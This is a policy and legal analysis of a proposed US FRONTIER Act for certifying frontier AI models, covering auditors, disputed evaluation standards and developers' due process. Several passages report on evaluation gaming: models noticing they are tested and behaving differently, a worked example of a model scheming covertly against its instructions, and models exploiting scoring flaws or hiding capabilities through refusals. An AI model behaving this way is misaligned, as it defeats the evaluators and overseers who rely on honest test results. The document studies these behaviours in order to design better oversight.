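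The tester who stopped on the third day would almost certainly be safe under that definition. And because the exception is limited to death and serious physical injury, companies that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue an IVO that had deliberately hidden the weakness behind it. The bill forbids IVOs to make knowing misrepresentations, but its civil penalties apply to developers, so the main sanction for the IVO would be losing its licence. (Lying to a federal agency is a crime under other law.)

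The argument for giving auditors immunity from liability is that nobody would take the job without it. An epidemic that killed a million people would cost $13 trillion at $13 million a life, and no insurer would cover a small testing firm for that much. Liability beyond what would bankrupt the firm would also add little deterrence.

That argument supports a limit on damages better than it supports near-total immunity. Congress could make an IVO liable for reckless work up to a fixed sum, perhaps several times its annual fees, and require it to carry insurance for that amount. An insurer would want to review the IVO's methods before setting a price, which would give the government a free second opinion on them. The limit would have to be low enough for insurers to cover, and they have very little data on AI catastrophes to use in setting prices.

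### Who could do the work

Nat Purser, US policy director at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Carrying out those provisions will require qualified auditors. Large accounting firms know how to run an audit but employ few people who can uncover a model's hidden capabilities. Specialist groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous autonomy and deception, have that expertise but are small. Developers also want these experts and can pay them far more, and strict rules on independence from the industry would exclude some who have worked in it.

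The government will also compete for this talent. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* cites the recent departure of Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, from CAISI as a sign that the office is already short of talent. Six companies have promised the SI Force to hire outside auditors by December 31, so several may be approaching the same few firms this month.

The July text would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who would take on the same duties. That would make the limited supply of specialists go further, since one good biology laboratory could work for every IVO, but a mistake by that laboratory would then appear in every IVO's report.

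### Access

An examiner can depend on a developer even if it takes no money from it. METR has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets it. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025), METR disclosed that OpenAI had shared the model's reasoning and answered detailed questions about its training, which is much better access than outside testers usually got. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication.

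Time is often the tighter limit. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025), in the *Financial Times*, reported that some testers had only days with new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reports that Apollo Research got an early version of the model on January 24, 2026, less than two weeks before its release. The model remarked so often that it was probably being tested that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's real behaviour without substantial further experiments.

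The FRONTIER Act would improve on this considerably. An IVO would not have to wait for an invitation, and its report would have to describe any material limit on its access. A developer could impose only narrow security rules. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the IVO would have seven days to report it. But the bill does not require an assessment before each release, so a model could be on sale for months before the IVO reported on it.

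Access to staff is the most fragile part, as a dispute at OpenAI showed in October 2026. On October 9, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that the reason given was the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

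Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the investigation. But a researcher at any developer now has a reason to check with a lawyer before answering a difficult question from an outside evaluator. The three said in a letter that they feared a chilling effect on open disagreement inside OpenAI.

The July text would help the evaluator more than the employee. A developer that stopped its staff from talking to an IVO would risk the bill's daily penalties for denying access, but one that fired a researcher a month after such a conversation might not have denied access at all, and the bill gives the researcher no claim. The bill's confidential channel takes reports of safety incidents, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation of the Act itself. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recommends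 restoring the June draft's protections, which employees could not have signed away.

Congress could add a narrower rule for IVOs, protecting any employee who answers an IVO's questions in good faith. This would burden developers little, because the IVO is already bound to keep their secrets. Without the rule, an IVO would depend mainly on documents, which may leave out tests that employees ran but never wrote up because they disliked the results.

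## How existing agencies settle disputed technical standards

Even an IVO with full access and no reason to please the developer would have to decide what its test results prove. A technical standard is contested when experts disagree about what to measure, how to measure it, or how much is enough. For the model that gives competent help with a pathogen, one expert might want to grade the model's answers, while another might want to test whether novices who use it get further in a laboratory than novices without it. Experts who agree on the laboratory test could still disagree about how much improvement is too much.

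Frontier AI tests raise all of these disputes. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. For *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), Khan and Hadfield-Menell collected 13 small open models' answers to the prompts of five popular safety tests, then had each test's scorer grade the same answers. On one set of prompts, one scorer rated about 97 percent of the answers unsafe and another rated 12 percent. The first counts almost any answer as unsafe and the second looks for specific harmful details, and both rules are defensible. Models also change their behaviour when they recognize a test, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026). In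 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) added in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Tests can make models look either safer or less safe than they are in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), all six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied at OpenAI did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.

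Other agencies have had to make safety decisions while experts were still arguing about the tests.

### Aducanumab

Since 1962, companies have had to show "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that a new drug works before they can sell it in the United States. The FDA has usually expected two convincing trials. Biogen had at most one for aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019, Biogen stopped both of its large trials because an interim analysis predicted failure. Once more data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 percent less than patients on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit.

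In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether the better trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 voted no and the other was uncertain. The FDA's own clinical reviewers favoured approval, but its statisticians did not.

The FDA has procedures for disputes with companies and for disputes among its own staff. A company can appeal a refusal to the official above the one who signed it, and then to that official's superior. Reviewers can put a written dissent in the file and ask their managers to resolve it. Biogen had no refusal to appeal, so the dispute over its drug aducanumab went up through the staff. The head of the biostatistics office wrote that the evidence did not support any kind of approval, but more senior officials, including the director of the FDA's drug center, disagreed.

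In June 2021 the FDA granted Biogen's drug accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measure reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The FDA used the amount of amyloid in the brain as the surrogate. An FDA official had told the committee the previous November that the agency was not using amyloid in that way, so the committee never voted on whether it was a suitable surrogate. Three members resigned after the approval. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024 without finishing the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

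The FDA published its reviews, including dissents, so outsiders could see where its statisticians and managers disagreed. Congress responded in December 2022 by authorizing the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

An AI certifier would have more trouble with surrogates than the FDA does. Every test of whether a model could help start an epidemic uses a surrogate, because nobody can run the real experiment. Drug regulators can later check whether patients with less amyloid do better, but an AI certifier would have nothing to check against until a disaster happened.

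### Seabrook's concrete

Anyone whose interests a reactor licence may affect can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a hearing. A licensing board of three judges, usually a lawyer and two scientists or engineers, hears the case. The objector must raise a specific complaint with some factual support. If the board accepts it, the company must prove that its application is sound.

The Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire has concrete that swells and cracks because of a slow chemical reaction. Its owner, NextEra, paid for tests on large concrete specimens at the University of Texas and used the results to propose limits and a monitoring schedule for the plant. In 2017 C-10, a local citizens' group, objected that the Texas specimens did not represent Seabrook's concrete. An engineering professor testified for the group at a hearing in September 2019. In August 2020 a Nuclear Regulatory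 Commission licensing board upheld the method but added four conditions, including more frequent measurements.

The objection therefore improved the standard, but it took more than three years. The NRC's staff had put the disputed method into effect in March 2019, six months before the hearing. The law allows this when the staff find that a change involves no significant hazard. An AI model could be obsolete before a board like this ruled on it.

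The NRC has also changed the kind of standard it applies. Its older rules were mostly prescriptive. After a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, it told plants to keep duplicate safety cables at least 20 feet apart or use one of a few other listed protections. An inspector can check the distance with a tape measure, but 20 feet may be excessive in one room and inadequate in another. Since 2004, plants have been able to use an alternative standard based partly on calculated fire risk.

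That calculation took decades to gain acceptance. The government published its first major estimate of reactor accident risks in 1975. Outside reviewers concluded in 1978 that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, and the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small leak of coolant, a type of accident the study had identified as important. The NRC did not adopt a general policy of using such estimates until 1995. Under the July FRONTIER text, assessors would weigh probabilities of catastrophe from the start, without a comparable record of component failures to calculate from.

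### Encryption

NIST approves encryption methods for the federal government, and much of the world copies its choices. For its most important standards, it holds open competitions in which it publishes requirements, accepts designs from anyone, and gives cryptographers years to try to break them. The competition for encryption that can resist quantum computers began with 69 accepted designs. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a web page that the agency still updates, lists six public conferences between 2018 and 2025. One design, SIKE, was still in the competition in 2022, when two researchers in Belgium broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The competition thus exposed the flaw before SIKE could become a standard.

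NIST did much worse with a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which it approved in 2006. Encryption keys must be made from unpredictable numbers. The NSA had designed the generator, and its formula contained constants that nobody outside the agency could account for. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret that let them predict the output, but NIST left the standard in place. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had planted a weakness. Within days NIST advised against using the generator, and the next year it dropped the generator from its draft standard.

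The objection took about seven years to succeed, although the mathematics had been public throughout. Withdrawing the standard did not remove it from products. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, found that someone had secretly altered the code in its firewalls. Outside researchers found that one of the changes replaced a constant in the same generator.

The NSA now writes the classified benchmark for frontier models under Executive Order 14409. Because the benchmark is classified, nobody outside the government can check it for flaws the way Microsoft researchers checked Dual_EC_DRBG, the random number generator they showed could contain a back door.

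NIST's latest dispute began on November 30, 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic published results that one of its models had found on lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's main quantum-resistant standards. The most prominent was a faster quantum attack on some lattice problems. Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the actual standards than the best older attacks do. The attack matters because it means that making the keys larger would add less security than cryptographers had believed. The group expected the attack to improve, and strongly recommended that NIST standardize more systems built on different mathematics,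 even if they are less efficient.

Three days later, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards, urged organizations to move to them faster, and called for reexamining its projections in light of AI's progress. A standards body can respond that fast when the standard and the attack are both public.

Disputes over a technical standard are harder to settle when the attack on it is secret. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on December 2 American security agencies disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The companies have not published those findings, so most cryptographers have to take the agencies' word for how serious the weaknesses are. If a certifier kept its reasons secret, everyone who used a certified model would have to trust its judgment in the same way.

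### Cars

Under a 1966 law, carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, and they need no federal approval before selling a new model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys some cars and tests them, and it can order a recall if a car fails to meet a standard or has a safety defect.

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. Autopilot requires drivers to keep paying attention, but no federal standard specified how well such a system had to check that they were, and Tesla and NHTSA disagreed about how much checking was enough. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla disputed NHTSA's analysis but recalled about two million cars and sent them new software with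 more warnings. Four months later NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the software had fixed the problem.

AI developers can also replace their software remotely, so the comparison is close for a model that runs on the company's servers. But NHTSA's case took 28 months even though the agency had hundreds of crashes to study, and a certifier concerned with rare catastrophes would not have comparable evidence.

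The 1966 car safety law also requires standards "in objective terms". In *Chrysler Corp. v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court sent back a rule on airbags because two crash-test dummies could both fit the rule's description and give different results for the same car. If Congress put the same requirement in an AI statute, a rule that specified a set of questions but not the scorer would probably fail it, since changing only the scorer moved the result from 12 to 97 percent in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study.

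### Choices for an AI certifier

| | Who must prove the case | Are the tests public? | Who may object | What happens to earlier approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | The company | Results mostly, after approval | The company, FDA staff, and outsiders by petition | FDA can withdraw them, usually slowly |
| Reactors | The company | Mostly, apart from trade secrets and security details | Anyone the licence may affect | Plants mostly keep the old rules |
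| Encryption | Designers, in open competition | Yes | Anyone | NIST phases old methods out |
| Cars | The government, after sale | Yes | Anyone, by petition | Recall |
| Frontier models (July FRONTIER text) | The government, before it can stop a model | A redacted IVO report | The developer on its own report; anyone on proposed rules | IVO must report within seven days that a favourable finding no longer holds |

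The burden of proof determines what happens when a test is inconclusive, as tests of frontier models often will be. If two weeks of testing leave it unclear whether a model's safeguards work, the developer can release the model only if the government bears the burden. The July FRONTIER text follows the approach for cars, which puts the burden on the government, while the MONITOR Act is closer to the approach for drugs, which puts it on the manufacturer. Congress could combine the two by putting the burden on the developer when it wants to publish a model's weights, which nobody can recall, and on the government when the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

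Public testing of encryption methods is difficult to copy for AI because a certifier has to keep its current test questions secret, whereas an encryption method stays strong after its designers publish it. The certifier could still publish its scoring rules and old questions, and let cleared outside scientists look for flaws in the current ones. The need to protect test questions does not justify all secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists points out that Executive Order 14409 sets no public criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, and wants NIST to publish some.

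A certifier also needs to hear from people who have nothing to gain from an approval. C-10 got better monitoring at Seabrook, and the Microsoft researchers and the FDA's statisticians were right to worry. Under the July text, a developer can respond to a harsh report from its IVO, but no procedure lets an outside scientist argue that a passing test was too easy. Congress could create one, with a short deadline to keep rival companies from using objections to delay a launch.

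How quickly an agency can revise a standard depends partly on the standard's legal form. Changing a binding rule normally requires notice and comment, which can take a year or more. A statute or rule could therefore set the required level of safety and let the certifier change its test methods through a faster process. If the methods effectively decided who passed, though, a developer could argue that they were also binding rules and needed notice and comment.

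Better tests will also cast doubt on old certificates. The NRC normally imposes a new requirement on an existing reactor only if the reactor needs it for adequate protection, or if the added safety justifies the cost. That is fair to an owner who has spent billions of dollars on construction, but an AI developer can change its safeguards much more cheaply. If certificates expired after six months, the longest interval the July text allows between IVO reports, developers would need a new test without anyone having to prove that the old test was wrong.

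### An FDA for AI?

In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. According to the Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that opposes the idea, the White House soon softened it. The order that President Trump signed in June expressly did not create a licensing requirement.

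In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto over what the company does next. Each part strengthens the other, because companies test more thoroughly when a sale depends on the results. A company that is always developing new products also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. That incentive would be strong for AI developers, which release new models every few months.

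Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval relies on conditions that frontier AI may not meet, though some of these gaps now look less serious than in 2024. The regulator has to be able to find the companies, which is easier when roughly five laboratories build frontier models at great expense. It also has to know what tests a company has run. Drug trials are hard to hide because they need registration, hospitals and patients, whereas a developer can test a model privately and withhold the result. An independent verification organization (IVO) with a legal right to records would partly fix this.

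Frontier AI also lacks other conditions that help drug approval work. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer or customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which may make it much more dangerous than the version the regulator reviewed. Unlike a failed drug, a model can also cause harm without being released, because thieves can steal it and its developer can use it internally. Approval that applies only to release would therefore come too late for some of the risk.

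Carpenter and Ezell think the most important gap is probably in measurement. Drug regulators know that many medicines damage the liver, they have good tests for the damage, and trials include enough patients to estimate how often it happens. Nobody has comparable indicators for an AI catastrophe, even after two more years of work on AI tests. This is the best argument against copying the FDA now.

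Carpenter and Ezell propose learning from lighter regulation first. In 1906 Congress let federal officials act against bad drugs only after sale. It required review before sale in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that under this plan the worst AI risks might occur before the regulator has learned enough. Follow-up is unreliable even at the FDA. They cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run follow-up studies.

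*Certified Safe* (2024) defends approval regulation for frontier AI, but recommends serious work on several preconditions before the government applies it. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the government should aim for a licence at all than about whether it is ready.

The Center for Data Innovation objects that requiring government permission for release inevitably makes technical decisions political. The risk is real, but it also exists without a licensing law, as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in discussing the suspension of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. According to Cato, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the models, even inside the United States, and Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut them down. Anthropic then had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted. Cato dislikes FDA-style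 approval but considers this informal process worse because it has no public standard, published reasons or proper appeal.

Cato's criticism of the secrecy is persuasive. Its claim that companies will face retaliation if they refuse voluntary tests is weaker, because Cato itself reports that Anthropic had worked with officials on testing and been assured that the model was safe. Cato is also too generous to the FDA, and the aducanumab committee would probably agree. Still, the FDA statisticians' objections to aducanumab are public, whereas the reasons Fable was considered too dangerous one month and safe enough the next are not known outside the talks.

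The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, draws a different lesson from drug regulation. It wants developers to show the benefits of their systems, using measures that go beyond profit and growth. This would fill a gap in the July FRONTIER text, which weighs catastrophic risk against "anticipated" benefits but, unlike drug regulation, doesn't require anyone to prove them.

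### What a certificate could honestly promise

If a certifier cannot yet measure safety as the FDA measures liver damage, it could still certify something narrower. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) examines which claims would hold up. The paper defines the differential as the rate of some behaviour under test conditions minus its rate in ordinary use. Suppose a model schemes, meaning that it covertly works against its instructions, in 5 percent of test runs, and the standard allows 10 percent. If other evidence shows that testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the differential is −20 points and the rate in ordinary use is 25 percent, so the model passes the test but violates the standard.

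An average score cannot show whether a model behaves differently when tested. A model that misbehaves in half of all tests and half of ordinary use has the same average as one that never misbehaves in tests and always does in use. A certifier would have to estimate the two rates separately, which is possible only if it can observe comparable behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen could do that for everyday decisions, such as how an agent responds to a warning. They found that telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose, correctly or incorrectly, changed the results substantially. A certifier therefore needs to know more than how often a model suspects a test. LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) makes this complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic reported that awareness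 of being tested had shaped a choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, but gave little indication of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Biological weapons have no ordinary use to compare with, so Vishwarupe and colleagues would consider a safety claim about the model undetermined, but a claim that it can do something dangerous would still stand.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "validity case" for each important claim, which sets out the evidence and limits reliance on the claim to what the evidence supports. A certificate that followed this approach would name the model version, the test methods, the scorer, how long the testing lasted and what access the testers had. It would also cover the problems that OpenAI wants outside evaluators to check for, such as models exploiting flaws in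 the scoring or refusals that hide what a model can do. It would then state that the testers failed to get dangerous help from the model under those conditions.

The statute would have to make that finding sufficient for release. If Congress instead required proof that a model is safe, an honest certifier might have to refuse nearly every application, and a certifier under pressure to approve would have to claim more than its tests had shown.

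## What a developer is owed before its model is refused or suspended

Safety tests are uncertain enough that a certifier will sometimes refuse or suspend a safe model. The Constitution forbids the federal government to take anyone's liberty or property "without due process of law", and this protects companies too. In practice, the government must usually explain its reasons and let the person or company respond.

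Anthropic got neither in June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order against foreign access that led it to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave no details of the danger. By its own account, Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and replied that the technique had only turned up minor software flaws that other public models could find. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

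Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Constitution requires less than that, and how much it requires depends on what the developer stands to lose.

### Applicants and licence holders

A state university in Wisconsin hired David Roth to teach for one year, then declined to rehire him without giving a reason. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing, because wanting the job did not make it his property. He needed a "legitimate claim of entitlement", which normally comes from a statute, contract or rule that limits the government's discretion. People who already hold a licence usually have such a claim. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court required Georgia to give a clergyman a hearing before suspending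 his driving licence after an accident.

First-time applicants have a weaker claim. The Court has never held that an applicant for a benefit has a claim of this kind, and many lower courts look at how much discretion the statute gives the official. A refused developer would have a decent claim if the MONITOR Act provided that its regulator "shall" approve any model that meets the standard, but a poor one if it provided only that the regulator "may" approve.

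But Roth wanted a government job, and a developer wants to sell something it made. Companies can now release models without anyone's permission. Congress may end that freedom by a general law without giving each company a hearing, but a refusal under that law would stop one company from using its own property. The closest precedent is *Willner v. Committee on Character and Fitness* (1963), which required a hearing for a man whom New York had refused to admit as a lawyer, although he had never held a New York licence. A developer would probably have some right to answer the evidence even on its first application.

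The APA also requires an agency to decide a licence application within a reasonable time and briefly explain a refusal. Before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, the agency must normally give the holder written notice of the problem and a chance to fix it, unless the holder acted wilfully or public health or safety requires faster action. These rules would also protect an IVO whose licence the Under Secretary wanted to revoke. If the holder of an expiring licence applies to renew it on time, the old licence stays in force until the agency decides. That rule would matter a great deal if AI certificates expired every six months, because a slow certifier would then extend old certificates without new tests.

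A certifier that only publishes findings may also owe the developer a hearing. Damage to a company's reputation is not enough by itself, but courts require due process when an official label also takes away a legal right (the "stigma-plus" rule). In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit applied the rule to Hesai, a Chinese company on the Pentagon's public list of "Chinese military companies", because the listing made it ineligible for some federal contracts. A published failing grade would probably also trigger the rule if federal agencies could not buy a model that had failed.

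### Three factors and two models

*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) sets the test for how much procedure a person should get. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits on the basis of medical reports and offered him a full hearing only afterwards. The Court held that this was enough. It weighed Eldridge's interest in the payments, the risk of a mistake and how far additional procedure would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of the additional procedure.

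Suppose the developer of the model that gives competent help with a pathogen has applied for a licence, and the certifier is about to refuse. The developer has a lot at stake, since a frontier model may be out of date within months. The risk of a mistake is considerable, for the same reasons that the tests are contested. A hearing before the refusal puts the public at almost no extra risk, because nobody can use the model in the meantime. The developer should therefore see the results and be able to reply in writing before the decision, but it probably has no right to anything like a trial. Delay is the bigger threat to an applicant, since a certifier that never decides has refused in practice, and "a reasonable time" is hard to enforce against an understaffed office. A statutory deadline would help applicants more than a longer hearing.

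If the model has been on sale for six months and millions of people use it, the developer has more to lose, including customers who have built products on the model. It also has evidence that the certifier lacks, such as records of how people have tried to misuse the model and whether they succeeded, so hearing from the developer would prevent more mistakes. But the model can help somebody build a weapon during the notice period. That period can be short, since an official who calls on Friday evening could have the company's answer on Saturday. The government could also block the dangerous use at once and hold a hearing before doing anything broader.

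The developer's customers would not get a hearing. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's certification, and the residents argued that they should be heard before they had to move. The Supreme Court disagreed because the government had acted against the home and affected the residents only indirectly. A hospital that relied on a suspended model would be in the same position. Congress could still require a short period for such customers to switch to another model whenever the danger allowed one.

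### Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon

A federal court has already applied *Mathews* to a frontier developer. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in early 2026. President Trump told every agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had violated the company's due process rights.

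The government's only written analysis was a four-page memorandum, which it produced after two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. The main concern in the memorandum was that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during a military operation. But Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon is running it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government did not defend its claim that Anthropic could do this in court. Anthropic could have cleared up the misunderstanding in one conversation, but it first learned the factual basis for the designation from the lawsuit.

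The government argued that the company could object afterwards. The US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that a real emergency can justify acting before hearing objections, as when a terrorist group might move its money before a freeze. It found no such urgency here and refused to accept a general appeal to national security instead.

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where it challenged Hegseth's second designation, made under a different statute. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend that designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a conflict. On September 25 it ruled for the government, two to one, finding that Hegseth had not exceeded any statutory or constitutional limit. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case,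 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The Washington ruling matters more for the FRONTIER Act, because under the July text only the federal courts in Washington can hear challenges to emergency orders. But both cases concerned the government's choice of suppliers, where courts give it the most freedom. An order that stops a company from serving anyone is harder to describe as a purchasing decision.

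### An emergency order from day to day

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, first by a provisional order and then by a final one. Before a provisional order, the Secretary must normally give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. The Secretary may skip these steps by determining in writing that the risk is too imminent to wait. The developer then gets that determination with the order, and must promptly get a chance to fix the problem.

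Suppose this text had been law on June 12, 2026, and Lutnick had used it against Fable 5 without notice. (The bill allows an order to cover only some categories of people, so it could even have been limited to foreign nationals.)

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| June 12 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| June 22 | Last day to apply for an expedited hearing |
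| July 22 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide, if the developer applied on June 22 |
| July 27 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| October 20 | A final order issued on July 22 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it for up to 90 more days |

The developer can shorten the provisional order by applying for a hearing quickly, because the order also lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision on the hearing. An application on June 13 would mean a decision by July 13 and an end to the order by July 20. The developer can also ask the Secretary to rescind the order at any time. The Secretary must answer within 14 days, so this is faster than the hearing for a developer with a simple factual correction.

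The order must describe with "reasonable particularity" where the danger comes from, and state the conditions for lifting it and any correction that would make the model acceptable. By Anthropic's account, the letter it received in June did not describe the source of the danger at all, and the bill would have made that letter unlawful. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define that phrase, but in federal purchasing rules on suspending contractors it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, well below the usual civil standard of more likely than not.

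A Secretary who ignored a developer's application for a hearing would lose the power to keep the model off the market. The Secretary can't issue a final order without deciding the application and, once the provisional order lapses, can't issue another against the same activity without materially different facts.

The bill's weaknesses are that it provides a hearing only on the provisional order and does not require an independent hearing officer. Each 90-day renewal needs a new written finding on current facts, but the developer gets no new hearing, even if the suspension lasts for years. The Secretary may appoint an officer to conduct the hearing, and the bill does not bar the official who recommended the order from serving. The Supreme Court held in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) that one body may both investigate a case and decide it, unless there is particular reason to suspect bias. A Secretary's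 public attacks on the company would be such a reason. Congress could easily avoid a claim of bias by requiring a hearing officer from outside the office that tested the model.

*Transformer*'s summary of the November revision shows no changes to any of this. If the government block in the revised scheme is separate from the emergency power, the bill will need to give developers a hearing there too.

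### Acting first and hearing later

Governments have long stopped dangerous things before hearing from their owners. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), mining companies challenged a law that required federal inspectors to immediately halt any mine that put the public in imminent danger. The Supreme Court upheld the law, reasoning that the government may act before a hearing to protect health and safety in an emergency, as long as a prompt hearing follows. The law let a mine operator ask the Secretary of the Interior for temporary relief and required the Secretary to answer within five days.

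Fourteen days for a rescission request and 30 for a hearing are slow by comparison. But Congress chose the five-day limit, and the Court has accepted longer waits. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) it upheld a law under which a suspended bank officer could wait 90 days for a decision after asking for a hearing. A grand jury had already found probable cause to indict that officer, however, whereas no independent body would have reviewed the Secretary's evidence. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) the Court ruled against New York, which had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The state did not have to hear him before suspending him, but it was unconstitutional not to assure him of a decision before the suspension ended.

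The FRONTIER timetable would probably survive a general challenge, because it guarantees a decision while the order is still in force and makes notice the normal rule. An individual order could still fail. The mining law tied imminent danger to harm that could reasonably happen before anyone could fix the problem, while the FRONTIER definition arguably covers dangers that are still years away. Even if the Secretary can suspend a model over such a distant danger, the definition can't justify skipping notice, because there is time to call the developer first. A court that followed the California ruling would ask the Secretary for evidence that the order couldn't wait a few days.

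### Secret evidence

A right to answer the evidence does little for a developer that can't see it. *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) arose after President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects it had bought in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used. The D.C. Circuit held that Ralls should have had notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but that the government didn't have to disclose the classified evidence.

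That compromise works when a good part of the case is unclassified. It works badly for the NSA's benchmarks under Executive Order 14409, where the test, the scoring and the threshold may all be secret. Crossing the threshold has no legal effect at present, so the NSA owes a developer no hearing. But if the Secretary of Commerce suspended a model because of its score, *Ralls* might entitle the developer to learn only that the model had scored too high. Because a scoring rule can change a result so much, that information alone would give the developer no basis for contesting the suspension.

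The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, requires more. In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), it held that the government should have tried to reduce the unfairness, for example by writing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the documents. A developer in California would lose the benefit of that ruling because the July text sends cases brought under it to Washington.

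The bill would entitle developers to more information than either court required. The Secretary must give the developer "all information" behind the order, and the hearing provision makes no exception for classified material. The sponsors did consider secrecy elsewhere in the bill, which lets the Secretary remove national security information from a published order and send Congress a classified annex. Read literally, the hearing rule would bar the Secretary from relying on the NSA's results without showing them to the developer. The government would reply that a court should not read the bill to override the President's control of secrets unless Congress is more explicit.

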